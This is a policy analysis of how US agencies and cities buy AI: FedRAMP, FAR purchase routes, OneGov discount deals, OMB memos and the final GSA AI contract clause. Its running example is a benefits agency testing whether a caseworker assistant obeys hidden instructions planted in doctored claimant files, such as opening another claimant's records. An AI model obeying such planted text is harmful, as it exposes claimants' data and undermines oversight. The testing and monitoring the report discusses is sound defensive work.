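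FedRAMP's newer process, 20x, also changes the evidence by having companies report measured security indicators rather than rely on narrative descriptions. In November 2026, the AI company Perplexity became the first to earn a "Class C" certification, roughly the old moderate level, under the full new rules (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*). ChatGPT already held a pilot version. Measured indicators should be harder to pad with reassuring prose, but they still concern the security of the service, so an assistant running on a certified service could tell caseworkers the wrong eligibility rule.

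### What certificates save a small agency

The best defence of certificates is that many agencies could not vet products themselves. A town with two IT staff, for example, cannot inspect a data centre. In the seven-city study, a privacy specialist said they had asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but did not know whether the answer was good. Officials in the study wanted somebody else to vet AI systems for them, perhaps through a certification program. Vetting by each agency can also be inconsistent. Before FedRAMP, federal agencies vetted cloud services separately and sometimes interpreted the same requirement differently.

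This defence is convincing where every customer relies on the same controls, such as encryption of stored files. It is weaker where performance depends on local rules and documents, because no general certificate covers those. A certificate also leaves the buyer with work to do, including monitoring. GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) examined eight cloud systems at four federal agencies and found that the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three and did not always review the monitoring reports that providers sent. The sample was too small to represent the whole government, but it included large departments with far more staff than a town has.

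Requiring a certificate too early can also exclude capable vendors. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has clarified that a company can win a cloud contract without already holding FedRAMP certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). A buyer that accepts uncertified vendors should say so in the solicitation and keep real claimants' files out of the system until the certificate is issued.

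Small agencies could also pool the work that certificates don't cover. The GovAI Coalition has planned a registry in which agencies report on AI products they have used, alongside the vendors' own FactSheets. After reviewing 13 federal AI purchases, GAO recommended that four agencies systematically collect lessons so that others could apply them. Ten towns buying similar benefits assistants could share the cost of one hidden-text test. Each town could then add 50 questions about its local rules, which its caseworkers could write and mark in a few days.

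## How commercial terms and buying routes limit access

A shared test helps a town only if its contract lets it run the test, and many public bodies never negotiate such a contract. Often, the buying route has already determined what an agency can inspect before any negotiation starts. Suppose the benefits agency's office software supplier announces that its word processor now includes an assistant that summarises files and drafts letters, free until next spring. Caseworkers could start using it within days under a licence the agency signed three years earlier, when nobody there had heard of hidden instructions. That licence probably gives the agency no right to see test results or logs.

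### Five routes to the same model

The most common route for federal AI purchases is Part 12 of the FAR, which covers commercial products and services, broadly those that vendors already sell to the public. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, compares the main routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology). Under Part 12, the parties start from the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy. Tillipman explains in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026) that an official generally cannot add a term that departs from customary commercial practice unless a statute requires it or the agency approves a waiver. To get a waiver under the codified FAR, the official must describe the customary practice and explain why it does not meet the government's needs. The vendor can still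 refuse the term or ask for more money.

Under the codified text, officials are also to rely on the vendor's own quality assurance before delivery, unless buyers in that market customarily inspect work in progress. The government may test the delivered product before accepting it. The benefits agency could therefore run its 200 doctored files through the finished assistant, but it would have no ready basis for demanding the developer's internal test records.

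When a vendor adds an AI feature through an upgrade to existing software, the original agreement covers it. To get audit rights over the feature, the agency has to renegotiate the whole agreement, which may also cover every employee's email and spreadsheets, so the vendor's default terms usually remain in place. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how the General Services Administration (GSA) bought maintenance-tracking software and received a chatbot it had not requested.

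Orders from GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, carry the terms GSA agreed with the contractor, and the ordering agency has little authority to change them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the schedule to buy generative AI that helps communities write disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed key deadlines. Its officials told GAO that the existing terms did not let them require the vendor to test the system after the award.

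Part 15, which governs negotiated purchases, gives agencies the most room within the FAR to write their own terms, but it takes time. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award. Under the codified FAR, an agency can also use Part 15 procedures to buy a commercial product, but Part 12's limits on unusual terms still apply. The agency can try to persuade the vendor during negotiation, but it has no extra power to require such terms.

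Other transactions (OTs) have no default terms, so whether an agency gets deep access can depend on how well it and the vendor are advised. Only agencies with authority from Congress may sign OTs, and GAO has found that they risk reducing accountability and transparency. The Defense Department used OTs in July 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies.

| Route | Who sets the terms | Usual audit and testing rights | What it takes to get more |
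| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial purchase (Part 12) | The vendor, apart from mandatory federal clauses | Testing on delivery, plus whatever the vendor offers other customers | A waiver or the vendor's consent, often for extra payment |
| Upgrade to an existing licence | Whoever negotiated the original agreement | Often nothing specific to AI | Reopening the whole software deal |
| GSA schedule order | GSA and the schedule contractor | Those in the master contract | A change by GSA, or a separate purchase |
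| Negotiated contract (Part 15) | The agency and the bidder | Those the agency asks for and the bidder accepts | Months or years, and expert staff |
| Other transaction | The agency and the company | No default | Bargaining power and good lawyers |

### Whether commercial buying leaves agencies blind

In her article "Buying Blind", Tillipman argues that these routes together amount to a failure of oversight. Few federal rules bind AI vendors directly, so most safeguards have to come from contracts. But federal policy pushes agencies to buy quickly and on commercial terms, which limits what those contracts can demand. Agencies end up with systems they cannot properly examine, and these gaps in oversight become operational problems once staff rely on the systems. The same terms also do little to protect agencies' data or prevent dependence on one vendor.

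It is less clear how far the law itself causes this. Tillipman notes that the government can insist on broader rights in commercial software than the public gets, although some AI services may not count as software. State governments offer a comparison because the FAR does not govern their purchases. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. They found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate and 5.3% concerned transparency, a category that includes audit rights and reporting duties.

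The 5.3% figure makes transparency terms look rarer than they are. It represents about 200 provisions, or nearly one per contract if spread evenly, and even a good audit clause would be a small part of a long contract. Still, a single clause, which might require only a quarterly report, is not much for a system that makes consequential decisions. States wrote these contracts without Part 12, so habit and lack of expertise probably explain much of the federal problem too.

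In *FAR from the APA*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, a US research and advocacy group, extend the argument to administrative law. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires federal agencies to explain how they reached a decision, and an agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. If a commercial model shapes a new regulation, the agency may not know which factors influenced the model's output. Goodwin and Salem argue that the agency needs at least information on how the developer trained the model, and that Part 12 is poorly suited to compelling the developer to disclose it. They conclude that agencies generally cannot comply with the APA if they buy a model for rulemaking through Part 12.

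Their main example is SweetREX, a tool that runs mainly on Google's Gemini. The Department of Government Efficiency used it to review more than a thousand sections of housing regulations, and staff who disagreed with its recommendations had to justify themselves in writing. The argument is persuasive here because the model's reasoning largely replaces the agency's. It is weaker where an official checks a draft against the statute and writes independent reasons that a court can review.

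Training records would also help less than Goodwin and Salem suggest. A list of the websites a developer trained on does not show whether prejudice on those sites affected a particular recommendation. An agency with an ordinary account could learn more by changing one irrelevant fact, such as a claimant's name, and comparing the answers. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to buy such systems through Part 15 instead. The limits on unusual terms can still apply to commercial products bought that way, so an agency would also need a waiver, a willing vendor or a system built to order.

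### The case for buying what the market sells

Congress passed the law behind Part 12 in 1994 so that the government could buy in a more businesslike way. The usual argument for commercial buying is speed, and it is a serious argument for AI. The veterans' officials who described awards taking two years told GAO that agencies are no longer buying innovation at that pace. A slow purchase can also be less safe if the agency ends up with an old model that resists attacks less well than newer ones.

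Supporters of commercial buying also worry that special terms will lead the best developers to stop selling to the government. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to Stanford research that GAO cites, and the leading companies get only a small share of their revenue from federal contracts. The law firm Baker Botts warned that a GSA clause proposed in 2026, which would override vendors' own terms, might make selling through GSA uneconomic for such companies. Special terms can also keep out small vendors, which may have no staff to handle government audits or accounting rules.

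These are good reasons not to write a custom contract for every office chatbot, but they do not show that commercial terms must exclude inspection. Whether a term is customary depends on which customers the agency looks at. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to obtain rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A vendor that accepts those terms from a bank will struggle to convince a benefits agency that audits are not normal commercial practice. A contracting officer could look for such terms during market research and cite them in the negotiation.

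Agencies that buy commercially can still test AI models before they commit. GSA told GAO that it was testing several models for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for USAi, its shared chatbot platform. GAO thinks it is too soon to say which approaches work best.

### AI for a dollar or less

In August 2025, GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates technology deals for the whole government, announced that agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each for a year (GSA, 2025). Within weeks it had agreed similar deals for Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* (2026).

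GSA made the ChatGPT offer available without a competition by changing the price list in an existing schedule contract with Carahsoft, a reseller that already offered products from more than 300 companies. An agency could then order the tool for a dollar, far below the value at which federal buyers must seek competing offers.

Ask Sage, a small company that sells AI tools to government, protested against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals and then the Google one. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports its objections that the deals sidestepped competition, risked locking agencies in and did not meet federal security requirements. In December 2025, GAO dismissed the ChatGPT protest in *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) without ruling on these objections. GAO treats a change to an existing contract as contract administration, which it does not review. It does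 review changes that go beyond the contract's original scope, but Ask Sage could not use this exception because, like Percipient.ai in its court case, it was not an actual or prospective bidder. It was one of Carahsoft's suppliers, and Carahsoft was unlikely to protest against its own contract. GAO dismissed the Claude protest on the same day.

The deals for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were due to end on 30 September 2026. GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the agency's new label for AI) listed these prices in late November:

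| Product | Price per agency in 2025 | Price in late November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | $1 | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 | $0.47 until February 2027 |

Perplexity and xAI, two other AI companies, were still charging agencies 25 and 42 cents until March 2027.

Before the renewals, Tillipman warned that agencies would lose their bargaining power once staff built their work around a tool. She described the danger as mostly behavioural, because people stay with a product to avoid the trouble of switching. Nina-Simone Edwards of Georgetown Law objected more broadly in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (2025) that the deals would make the government reliant on a few companies and leave employees to correct the tools' mistakes.

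The renewals so far partly support this warning. Agencies that paid a dollar now pay more as their staff use ChatGPT or Claude more. But OpenAI's new deal requires no minimum spend, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that the company waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, which would have come to $900,000 a year for 5,000 caseworkers. Competition from rivals that still charge cents presumably helped GSA get those terms. It is harder to judge whether agencies kept any leverage over audits and testing. GSA says the OpenAI agreement includes its own AI terms to help safeguard government data, but that is narrower than a right to inspect the model's behaviour.

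GSA defends the deals by saying that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. A cheap year could be a good trial if the agency treats it as one. The benefits agency could limit access to 50 caseworkers, run its hidden-text test and keep the old way of working in place, then negotiate while it could still do without the tool. It would lose that opportunity if it gave the tool to all 5,000 caseworkers on the first day. GSA credits the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings, but if that figure values licences at commercial prices, it includes savings on many licences that agencies would never have bought.

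### How the EU treats a suspiciously low price

An EU buyer that received a €1 bid in a competition would have to ask the bidder to explain it, because Article 69 of the 2014 Directive requires this when a bid appears abnormally low. The bidder might point to an efficient technical solution or unusually favourable conditions. The buyer may reject the bid if the evidence does not adequately explain the price, and must reject it if the price is low because the bidder breaches certain environmental, social or labour laws.

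In *Tax-Fin-Lex* (2020), the Court of Justice considered a company's bid of zero to give Slovenia's interior ministry access to a legal database. The company expected to gain a reference and access to a new market. The Court held that those benefits were too uncertain to count as payment, and that a contract under which the buyer owes nothing is not a public contract under the Directive. Even so, the ministry had to ask the company for an explanation before it could reject the bid.

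For AI, that explanation could be valuable because a vendor would have to say whether it expected to recover its costs through later prices or absorb them as marketing. The agency could also ask who would pay for support and retesting. But a rich developer could probably show that it can afford the loss and will perform the contract. Article 69 mainly protects buyers against bids that are too cheap to be reliable, and it does not oblige them to reject a price designed to create dependence.

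The duty has a gap much like the American one. The Directive's value thresholds depend on the total the buyer expects to pay, including options and renewals. A one-year deal for €1 with no renewal option could therefore fall below them, as could a gift, which involves no payment.

In American law, "buying-in" means bidding below cost in the hope of recovering the loss later. Federal agencies may accept a fixed price below cost, but under the FAR they should seek a price commitment for as much of the programme as practical. The benefits agency could do this by asking for an option to buy a second and third year, with audit rights, at prices fixed now.

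### City purchases that never reach a tender

US cities often acquire AI without a tender in which they could ask such questions. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* is based on interviews with 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them.

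The researchers conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside formal tenders. Staff can buy cheap subscriptions with a government purchasing card, and one city's generative AI pilot cost $5. Cities also use free services, accept donations or "piggyback" on a contract that another government negotiated. Adding questions to a city's tender documents affects none of these purchases, and cities generally accept the vendor's terms unchanged. The conclusion is based on accounts from 19 people, mostly in larger cities, and not on a count of purchases. But it is consistent with a dataset of state AI contracts that Kim and Kesari examined, in which more than four in five contracts came through one cooperative purchasing programme. A weakness in one master contract can therefore spread to dozens of governments.

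A gift can avoid scrutiny altogether. In 2018 the public learned that New Orleans police had been using predictive software from the data company Palantir to decide where to send officers. Palantir had donated it, so the deal did not trigger the usual council debate and approval, and key officials did not know it existed, according to Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*

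Staff had trouble questioning vendors even when they had the chance. Some did not know what to ask, and vendors rarely volunteered basic information. One team bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. Vendors became harder to question once a contract was running. They added AI features to software that cities already used and refused to let some cities switch them off, or to keep city data out of training. One city stopped paying for Zoom because its AI notetaker made staff uncomfortable, but others could not so easily drop software they relied on every day. Another city found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls.

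Three of the cities had responded by setting up an AI review outside formal tenders, so that IT specialists could also examine free and cheap tools. Such a review works only if staff know they have to request it. One large city had a simpler safeguard, which was to send anything involving a vendor through central procurement and require a contract and a defined scope of work even for donations. That rule would have brought Palantir's gift to the attention of the New Orleans officials who never heard about it.

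## What US federal memos and the GSA contract clause require

Unlike cities, federal agencies have the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to tell them which terms to put in AI contracts. But OMB's memos bind only the agencies, so an agency that must monitor a model still has to get the vendor to agree. Part 12 of the FAR makes it hard to insist on unusual terms in a commercial purchase. In autumn 2026, GSA issued a contract clause, 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation, that imposes some of these requirements directly on vendors and overrides their standard terms.

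### Four memos in fifteen months

OMB issued its first memo on buying AI under President Biden and three more on AI under President Trump.

| Memo | AI covered | What agencies must do | Timing | Main exemptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-24-18, September 2024, now replaced | AI that agencies buy, with extra rules where it affects rights or safety | Write contracts that support the required risk management | Contracts for AI affecting rights or safety by December 2024, others from March 2025 | Intelligence agencies, national security systems, common products with embedded AI, a contractor's incidental use |
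| M-25-21, April 2025 | AI that agencies use, with minimum practices for high-impact AI | Test, assess and monitor high-impact AI | Minimum practices in place within a year | National security systems, with waivers for some other uses |
| M-25-22, April 2025 | AI that agencies buy | Test offers where practicable, and secure terms on data, monitoring and switching vendors | Solicitations and renewals from about the end of September 2025 | Largely the same as M-24-18 |
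| M-26-04, December 2025 | Large language models (LLMs) that agencies buy | Get enough information to judge whether a model follows the "unbiased AI principles" | Agency procedures updated by March 2026 | Exceptions for national security systems |

M-24-18 covered contracts that agencies had already signed. Young gave agencies until 1 November 2024 to identify every contract associated with AI that affected people's rights or safety, and until 1 December to bring those contracts into compliance. Its replacement, M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), applies only to new solicitations, renewals and extensions, starting 180 days after 3 April 2025. Because M-25-22 cancelled M-24-18 immediately, neither memo appears to have covered solicitations issued during those six months. GSA announced its one-dollar ChatGPT deal in that period.

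M-24-18 also set extra requirements for generative AI and for biometric systems such as face recognition. In M-25-22, OMB instead promised "playbooks" on these technologies to help agencies with market research.

### Duties and suggestions in M-25-22

Before awarding a contract, an agency must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". An agency could use a deadline or a lack of staff as an excuse to test less. But an official who wants to run the hidden-text test can cite the memo to a manager who thinks the vendor's brochure is enough.

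The contract must let the agency regularly monitor the system's performance and risks, for example every three or six months. Vendors must provide the access and time the agency needs for an independent evaluation. For that evaluation, the agency must use data it has defined, which should resemble real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. A secret set of doctored claimants' files would fit this description.

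OMB also lets the vendor run the tests where that is most appropriate. The agency must then watch the testing closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce, "if practicable". A vendor could cite that qualifier to justify supplying a summary that nobody can check, so the contract should specify which records the agency will receive.

Some contract terms that matter for safety after the award are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, and that the vendor restore the old version if it doesn't. Agencies should also "consider" asking for notice of new AI features. The benefits agency could omit all of these terms and still comply. It might then discover in a quarterly test that the latest version obeys hidden instructions, and have no right to get the previous version back. The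 memo's list of contract terms also doesn't include a separate duty to report incidents.

To decide whether a common commercial product is exempt, agencies ask whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that corrects spelling is exempt, but one that an agency buys mainly for its AI features probably is not. The free assistant that appears in the benefits agency's office software is harder to classify, because the agency bought the software to write letters but caseworkers may soon use it mostly to summarise claims.

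### How the high-impact label works

AI is considered high-impact when an agency uses its output as a principal basis for a significant decision. M-25-21 presumes that decisions about access to federal benefits qualify.

A caseworker decides every claim in the benefits agency's plan, so the agency might argue that its assistant is only a drafting tool. That argument holds if caseworkers read the claimant's file and use the summary to find information in it, but not if they approve whatever the summary suggests without opening the file. The same product could therefore be high-impact in one office and not in another, and the vendor can't know which. This is why M-25-22 requires agencies to determine early, as far as practicable, whether a use is high-impact, and to tell bidders in the solicitation when they can.

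The label triggers duties before and after deployment, and the agency needs something from the vendor for each of them.

- The agency has to test the system under realistic conditions before using it. It can do this without seeing the model's code, by sending questions and studying the answers, but it needs access to the exact version it will use.
- It has to complete an AI impact assessment, which covers the system's purpose, the quality of the data behind it and the likely effects on people. Officials can describe the effects on claimants themselves. Only the developer can describe the training data, so OMB advises agencies to require enough descriptive information to complete the assessment.
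- Once the system is running, the agency has to monitor it for declining performance and harm. For that it needs logs, continued access for testing and news of changes to the model.

M-25-21 also requires trained staff, human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal, which depend mostly on the agency.

It makes sense to put these duties on the agency, because OMB supervises agencies and a developer that sells one model to thousands of customers cannot judge what a wrong answer would do to a particular claimant. But if the vendor refuses to cooperate, the agency is the one breaking the rules. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices for a high-impact use, and has no waiver, is supposed to stop using the system. That gives it a credible reason to reject an uncooperative bidder. But once 5,000 caseworkers have come to rely on the assistant two years later, the same rule gives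 officials a reason to decide that the use was never high-impact.

### The "unbiased AI principles"

M-26-04 implements Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. The order allows agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025), truth-seeking requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Ideological neutrality bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

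The memo requires agencies to get enough information from vendors to judge compliance. At a minimum, they must request the acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Large developers already publish most of this material, which has the usual limits of documents vendors write about their own products. An agency can ask for more, such as details of the developer's bias tests or of changes that a reseller made to the model.

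Neutrality is much harder to measure than obedience to hidden text. The benefits agency could compare answers to 100 pairs of questions that differ only in which party the claimant supports. If the assistant drafts a friendlier letter for one party's supporters, it has plainly failed. But when a caseworker asks whether work requirements help claimants find jobs, one reviewer may think a neutral answer gives each side equal space, while another thinks it should follow the balance of the evidence. The agency has no answer key to settle which reviewer is right. The principles of accuracy and neutrality can also conflict, because an accurate answer sometimes favours one party's position.

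The ban on intentionally built-in judgements is also hard to verify, because a slanted answer might come from a deliberate instruction, from the people who rated answers during training, or from the websites the model learned from. Testing can reveal the slant but not whether the developer intended it. Documents may show intent, but a developer that wanted to hide it would be unlikely to record it in a model card.

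### The GSA clause in three versions

GSA published the first draft of its clause for the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have put the clause in every contract "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Hogan Lovells' *Comments on GSA’s proposed AI clause due March 20, 2026* (2026) lists the duties contractors would have had, including using only AI developed and produced in the United States, disclosing every AI system in the supply chain within 30 days of award, and reporting security or performance incidents within 72 hours.

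The draft would also have overridden vendors' commercial terms. For about a decade, GSA had instead tried to match commercial software terms where the law allowed, according to JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*. After vendors objected, GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April.

The second draft, of 17 June, covered only LLMs that process government data, but it extended beyond schedule contracts, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). It also added several protections for contractors, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). GSA dropped a broad licence to use contractors' systems for "any lawful Government purpose", let contractors withhold trade secrets from the required documentation,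 and promised written notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating a contract for cause.

GSA held a listening session in July, received more than 75 comments and issued the final text at the end of September. The clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on 19 October. Like the FAR deviations, it applies before formal rulemaking, and it stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

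| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Schedule contracts for AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | LLM products the government is buying that handle its data, including productivity tools |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles" | The principles, with a ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements | "Reasonable efforts" on factual answers, and documents about the principles on request |
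| Suspension | For "performance issues" | Until the vendor satisfactorily addresses the issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays reasonable costs if it breaks the principles | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

### Which purchases the final clause reaches

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent, an AI-enabled document tool or a similar product in which the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause is automatically deleted from the contract if the contractor uses an LLM only on its own internal systems, or if the product's LLM features are not required, not accessed by the government and not used to process government data.

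Because the GSA clause includes productivity tools, it covers many assistants that M-25-22 might miss through its exemption for common products. It would still not automatically cover the free assistant in the benefits agency's word processor, which arrived under an older licence. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) lets contracting officers add new GSA terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor must get something in return. The instruction covers GSA's own contracting offices, so another agency that runs its own purchase would have to write similar terms itself.

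The clause also does not cover AI other than LLMs. If the benefits agency bought a statistical model that picks claimants for fraud checks, that use could well be high-impact under M-25-21, yet the clause would give the agency no right to test the model.

Where the clause applies, it takes precedence over the vendor's policies, terms of service and click-through agreements. A vendor's standard ban on adversarial testing, for example, cannot block tests that the clause allows, although this precedence does not by itself give the agency any information.

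### What an agency can check under the clause

The clause's most useful safety term is the government's right to run automated assessments of the LLM. These assessments can cover "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government" (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may apply its own benchmarks to the live product, with the settings its staff work with, and the contractor owes best efforts to supply the necessary tools (Zava 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The benefits agency could therefore test the assistant its caseworkers use, with the bidder's filters and search tool in place.

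The clause gives the agency a right to automated assessments, so the agency should add a separate term if it wants skilled people to spend 40 hours attacking the assistant. It also has to supply its own tests, and will get little from the clause if it doesn't write any doctored files.

The duty on factual answers is weaker. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM to answer factual questions, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. The agency can count wrong answers about eligibility rules, but a high count would not prove a breach, because the contractor could still have made reasonable efforts. An agency that needs a specific accuracy rate, such as 97%, must put it in its own specification.

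| Term | What the agency can verify | What it has to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Whether the product it bought has an LLM feature | Whether the contractor's other LLM use is purely internal |
| Reasonable efforts on factual answers | Whether answers to its own questions are correct | How much effort went into training |
| Automated assessments | How the deployed system behaves in its tests | Behaviour that the tests do not cover |
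| Notice of weakened guardrails within seven days | Whether a retest gives worse results | When the vendor noticed the change, and how hard it looked |
| Notice of a material violation within 72 hours | Whether a notice arrived on time, if it learns of the violation some other way | Whether the vendor has reported every violation |
| Suspension | Whether a repaired system passes a retest | Why the system failed |
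| Flow-down to subcontractors | Whether signed terms and attestations exist | Whether subcontractors follow them |
| Capped decommissioning costs | Its own bills for removing the system | Little, but the agency pays anything above the cap |
| Record of the system's actions | Which sources and tools the system recorded using | Unrecorded actions, and the model's reasoning |
| Deletion of data at the end | Whether the contractor supplied a written record | Whether copies remain |

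Government reviewers can also get a summary of an AI agent's intermediate steps, to the extent that the system records them. Such a summary could show whether a hidden instruction made the benefits assistant open another claimant's file. GSA acknowledges in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". If the product lacks a required recording function at contract award, the vendor may develop it afterwards on a best-efforts basis, so the agency should ask to see a sample before signing.

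### When the vendor has to report a problem

The contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers less accurate or truthful. According to Zava, the notice must explain the change and its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and what harm the evaluation found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, and caseworkers may have been using the new version for weeks by then. A contractor that rarely tests will also find fewer problems to report.

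The agency can partly compensate by rerunning its own tests. Suppose the assistant originally obeys 1% of doctored files, and the agency flags a problem whenever the assistant obeys more than two in a fresh set of 200. If an update raises the rate to 5%, the test flags a problem more than 99% of the time. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the test flags it about 76% of the time, but it also flags an unchanged assistant about 32% of the time. Testing 200 files is enough to catch a badly broken guardrail, but the agency needs the vendor's notice or a much larger test to catch a small decline.

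The 72-hour deadline applies to material violations of the clause, such as using claimants' data for a forbidden purpose. Neither deadline clearly covers a serious failure that involves no change to the model and no breach. For example, the assistant might misread an eligibility rule from the first day and mislead hundreds of claimants despite the vendor's reasonable efforts. The benefits agency should therefore add its own requirement that the vendor report serious faults, and define "serious" by the effect on claimants.

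Before discontinuing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor alongside it, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. If another company controls the timing, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available.

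If the agency finds a problem, it can suspend use of the LLM at any time without first proving a breach. After terminating a contract for cause, it can recover decommissioning costs, such as moving records to another system, up to 25% of the affected order. If decommissioning cost $500,000 on a $1.2 million order, the agency could recover at most $300,000 and would have to pay the other $200,000 itself. The cap therefore gives it some reason to keep a mediocre product.

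### Who answers for somebody else's model

The strongest industry objections concerned responsibility. The benefits agency's main contractor may be an integrator that runs another company's model on a third company's cloud. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that the June draft assumed the contractor owned and operated the model. Its example was a duty to certify, within 30 days of award, whether the LLM was configured to comply with foreign laws or policies. Model providers typically do not share that information with customers, so an integrator could break the contract through no fault of its own. The coalition wanted a safe harbour for contractors whose model provider refused to cooperate.

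Others disagreed about who should carry the duties. The software trade group BSA asked GSA to limit the clause to LLM developers, because companies that provide services based on an LLM probably could not comply. Nvidia objected to putting duties on developers of open models, who publish their models for anyone to download and may never receive government data. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's AI does (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). If GSA had accepted all three arguments, nobody would have been responsible for an open model running on a commercial platform.

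GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Under the final text, the contractor must pass the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data. The contractor must use best efforts to vet them and remains responsible for the whole clause. GSA also exempted fully open models, whose code and training data are public, from the requirement to pass down its foreign-control rules. The exemption does not cover models for which only the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are public.

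Nvidia's principle makes sense for confidentiality, because a company that never holds claimants' files cannot leak them. It works less well for safety, because how readily a model obeys hidden text depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and a developer that publishes its model and has no further involvement has no duty to tell the agency about faults it finds later. The integrator could add filters and run its own tests, but it can report only faults that it finds itself or that are made public. For an open model, the benefits agency should ask the integrator to name the person who will watch for reported faults and to test each fix before installing it.

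GSA did not grant the safe harbour the coalition sought, but qualifiers such as "reasonable efforts" and "best efforts" partly serve the same purpose. They make the clause more realistic for integrators to meet, but also make it harder for the agency to prove that a contractor did too little.

### What the other comments changed

The coalition complained that the clause might cover contractors' routine use of AI for drafting and research, so GSA limited the clause to products the government is buying. GSA also protected proprietary material that contractors develop independently after the award, which the June definition had left out. But the coalition had also asked GSA to exclude all AI features in commercial products, and GSA did nearly the opposite by naming document and productivity tools.

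Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that GSA had no authority to make a governmentwide rule and that the clause was incompatible with customary commercial practice. GSA went ahead with the rule and kept the clause's priority over vendors' terms. The PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, had welcomed several of the June revisions but wanted the new duties phased in. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, thinks parts of the final text could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

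Vendors, scholars and civil liberties groups criticised the unbiased AI principles, and GSA removed them from most of the clause. Tillipman, who had criticised the March draft, welcomed the removal, saying the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). GSA could not drop the principles entirely because the executive order still applies, and contractors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request.

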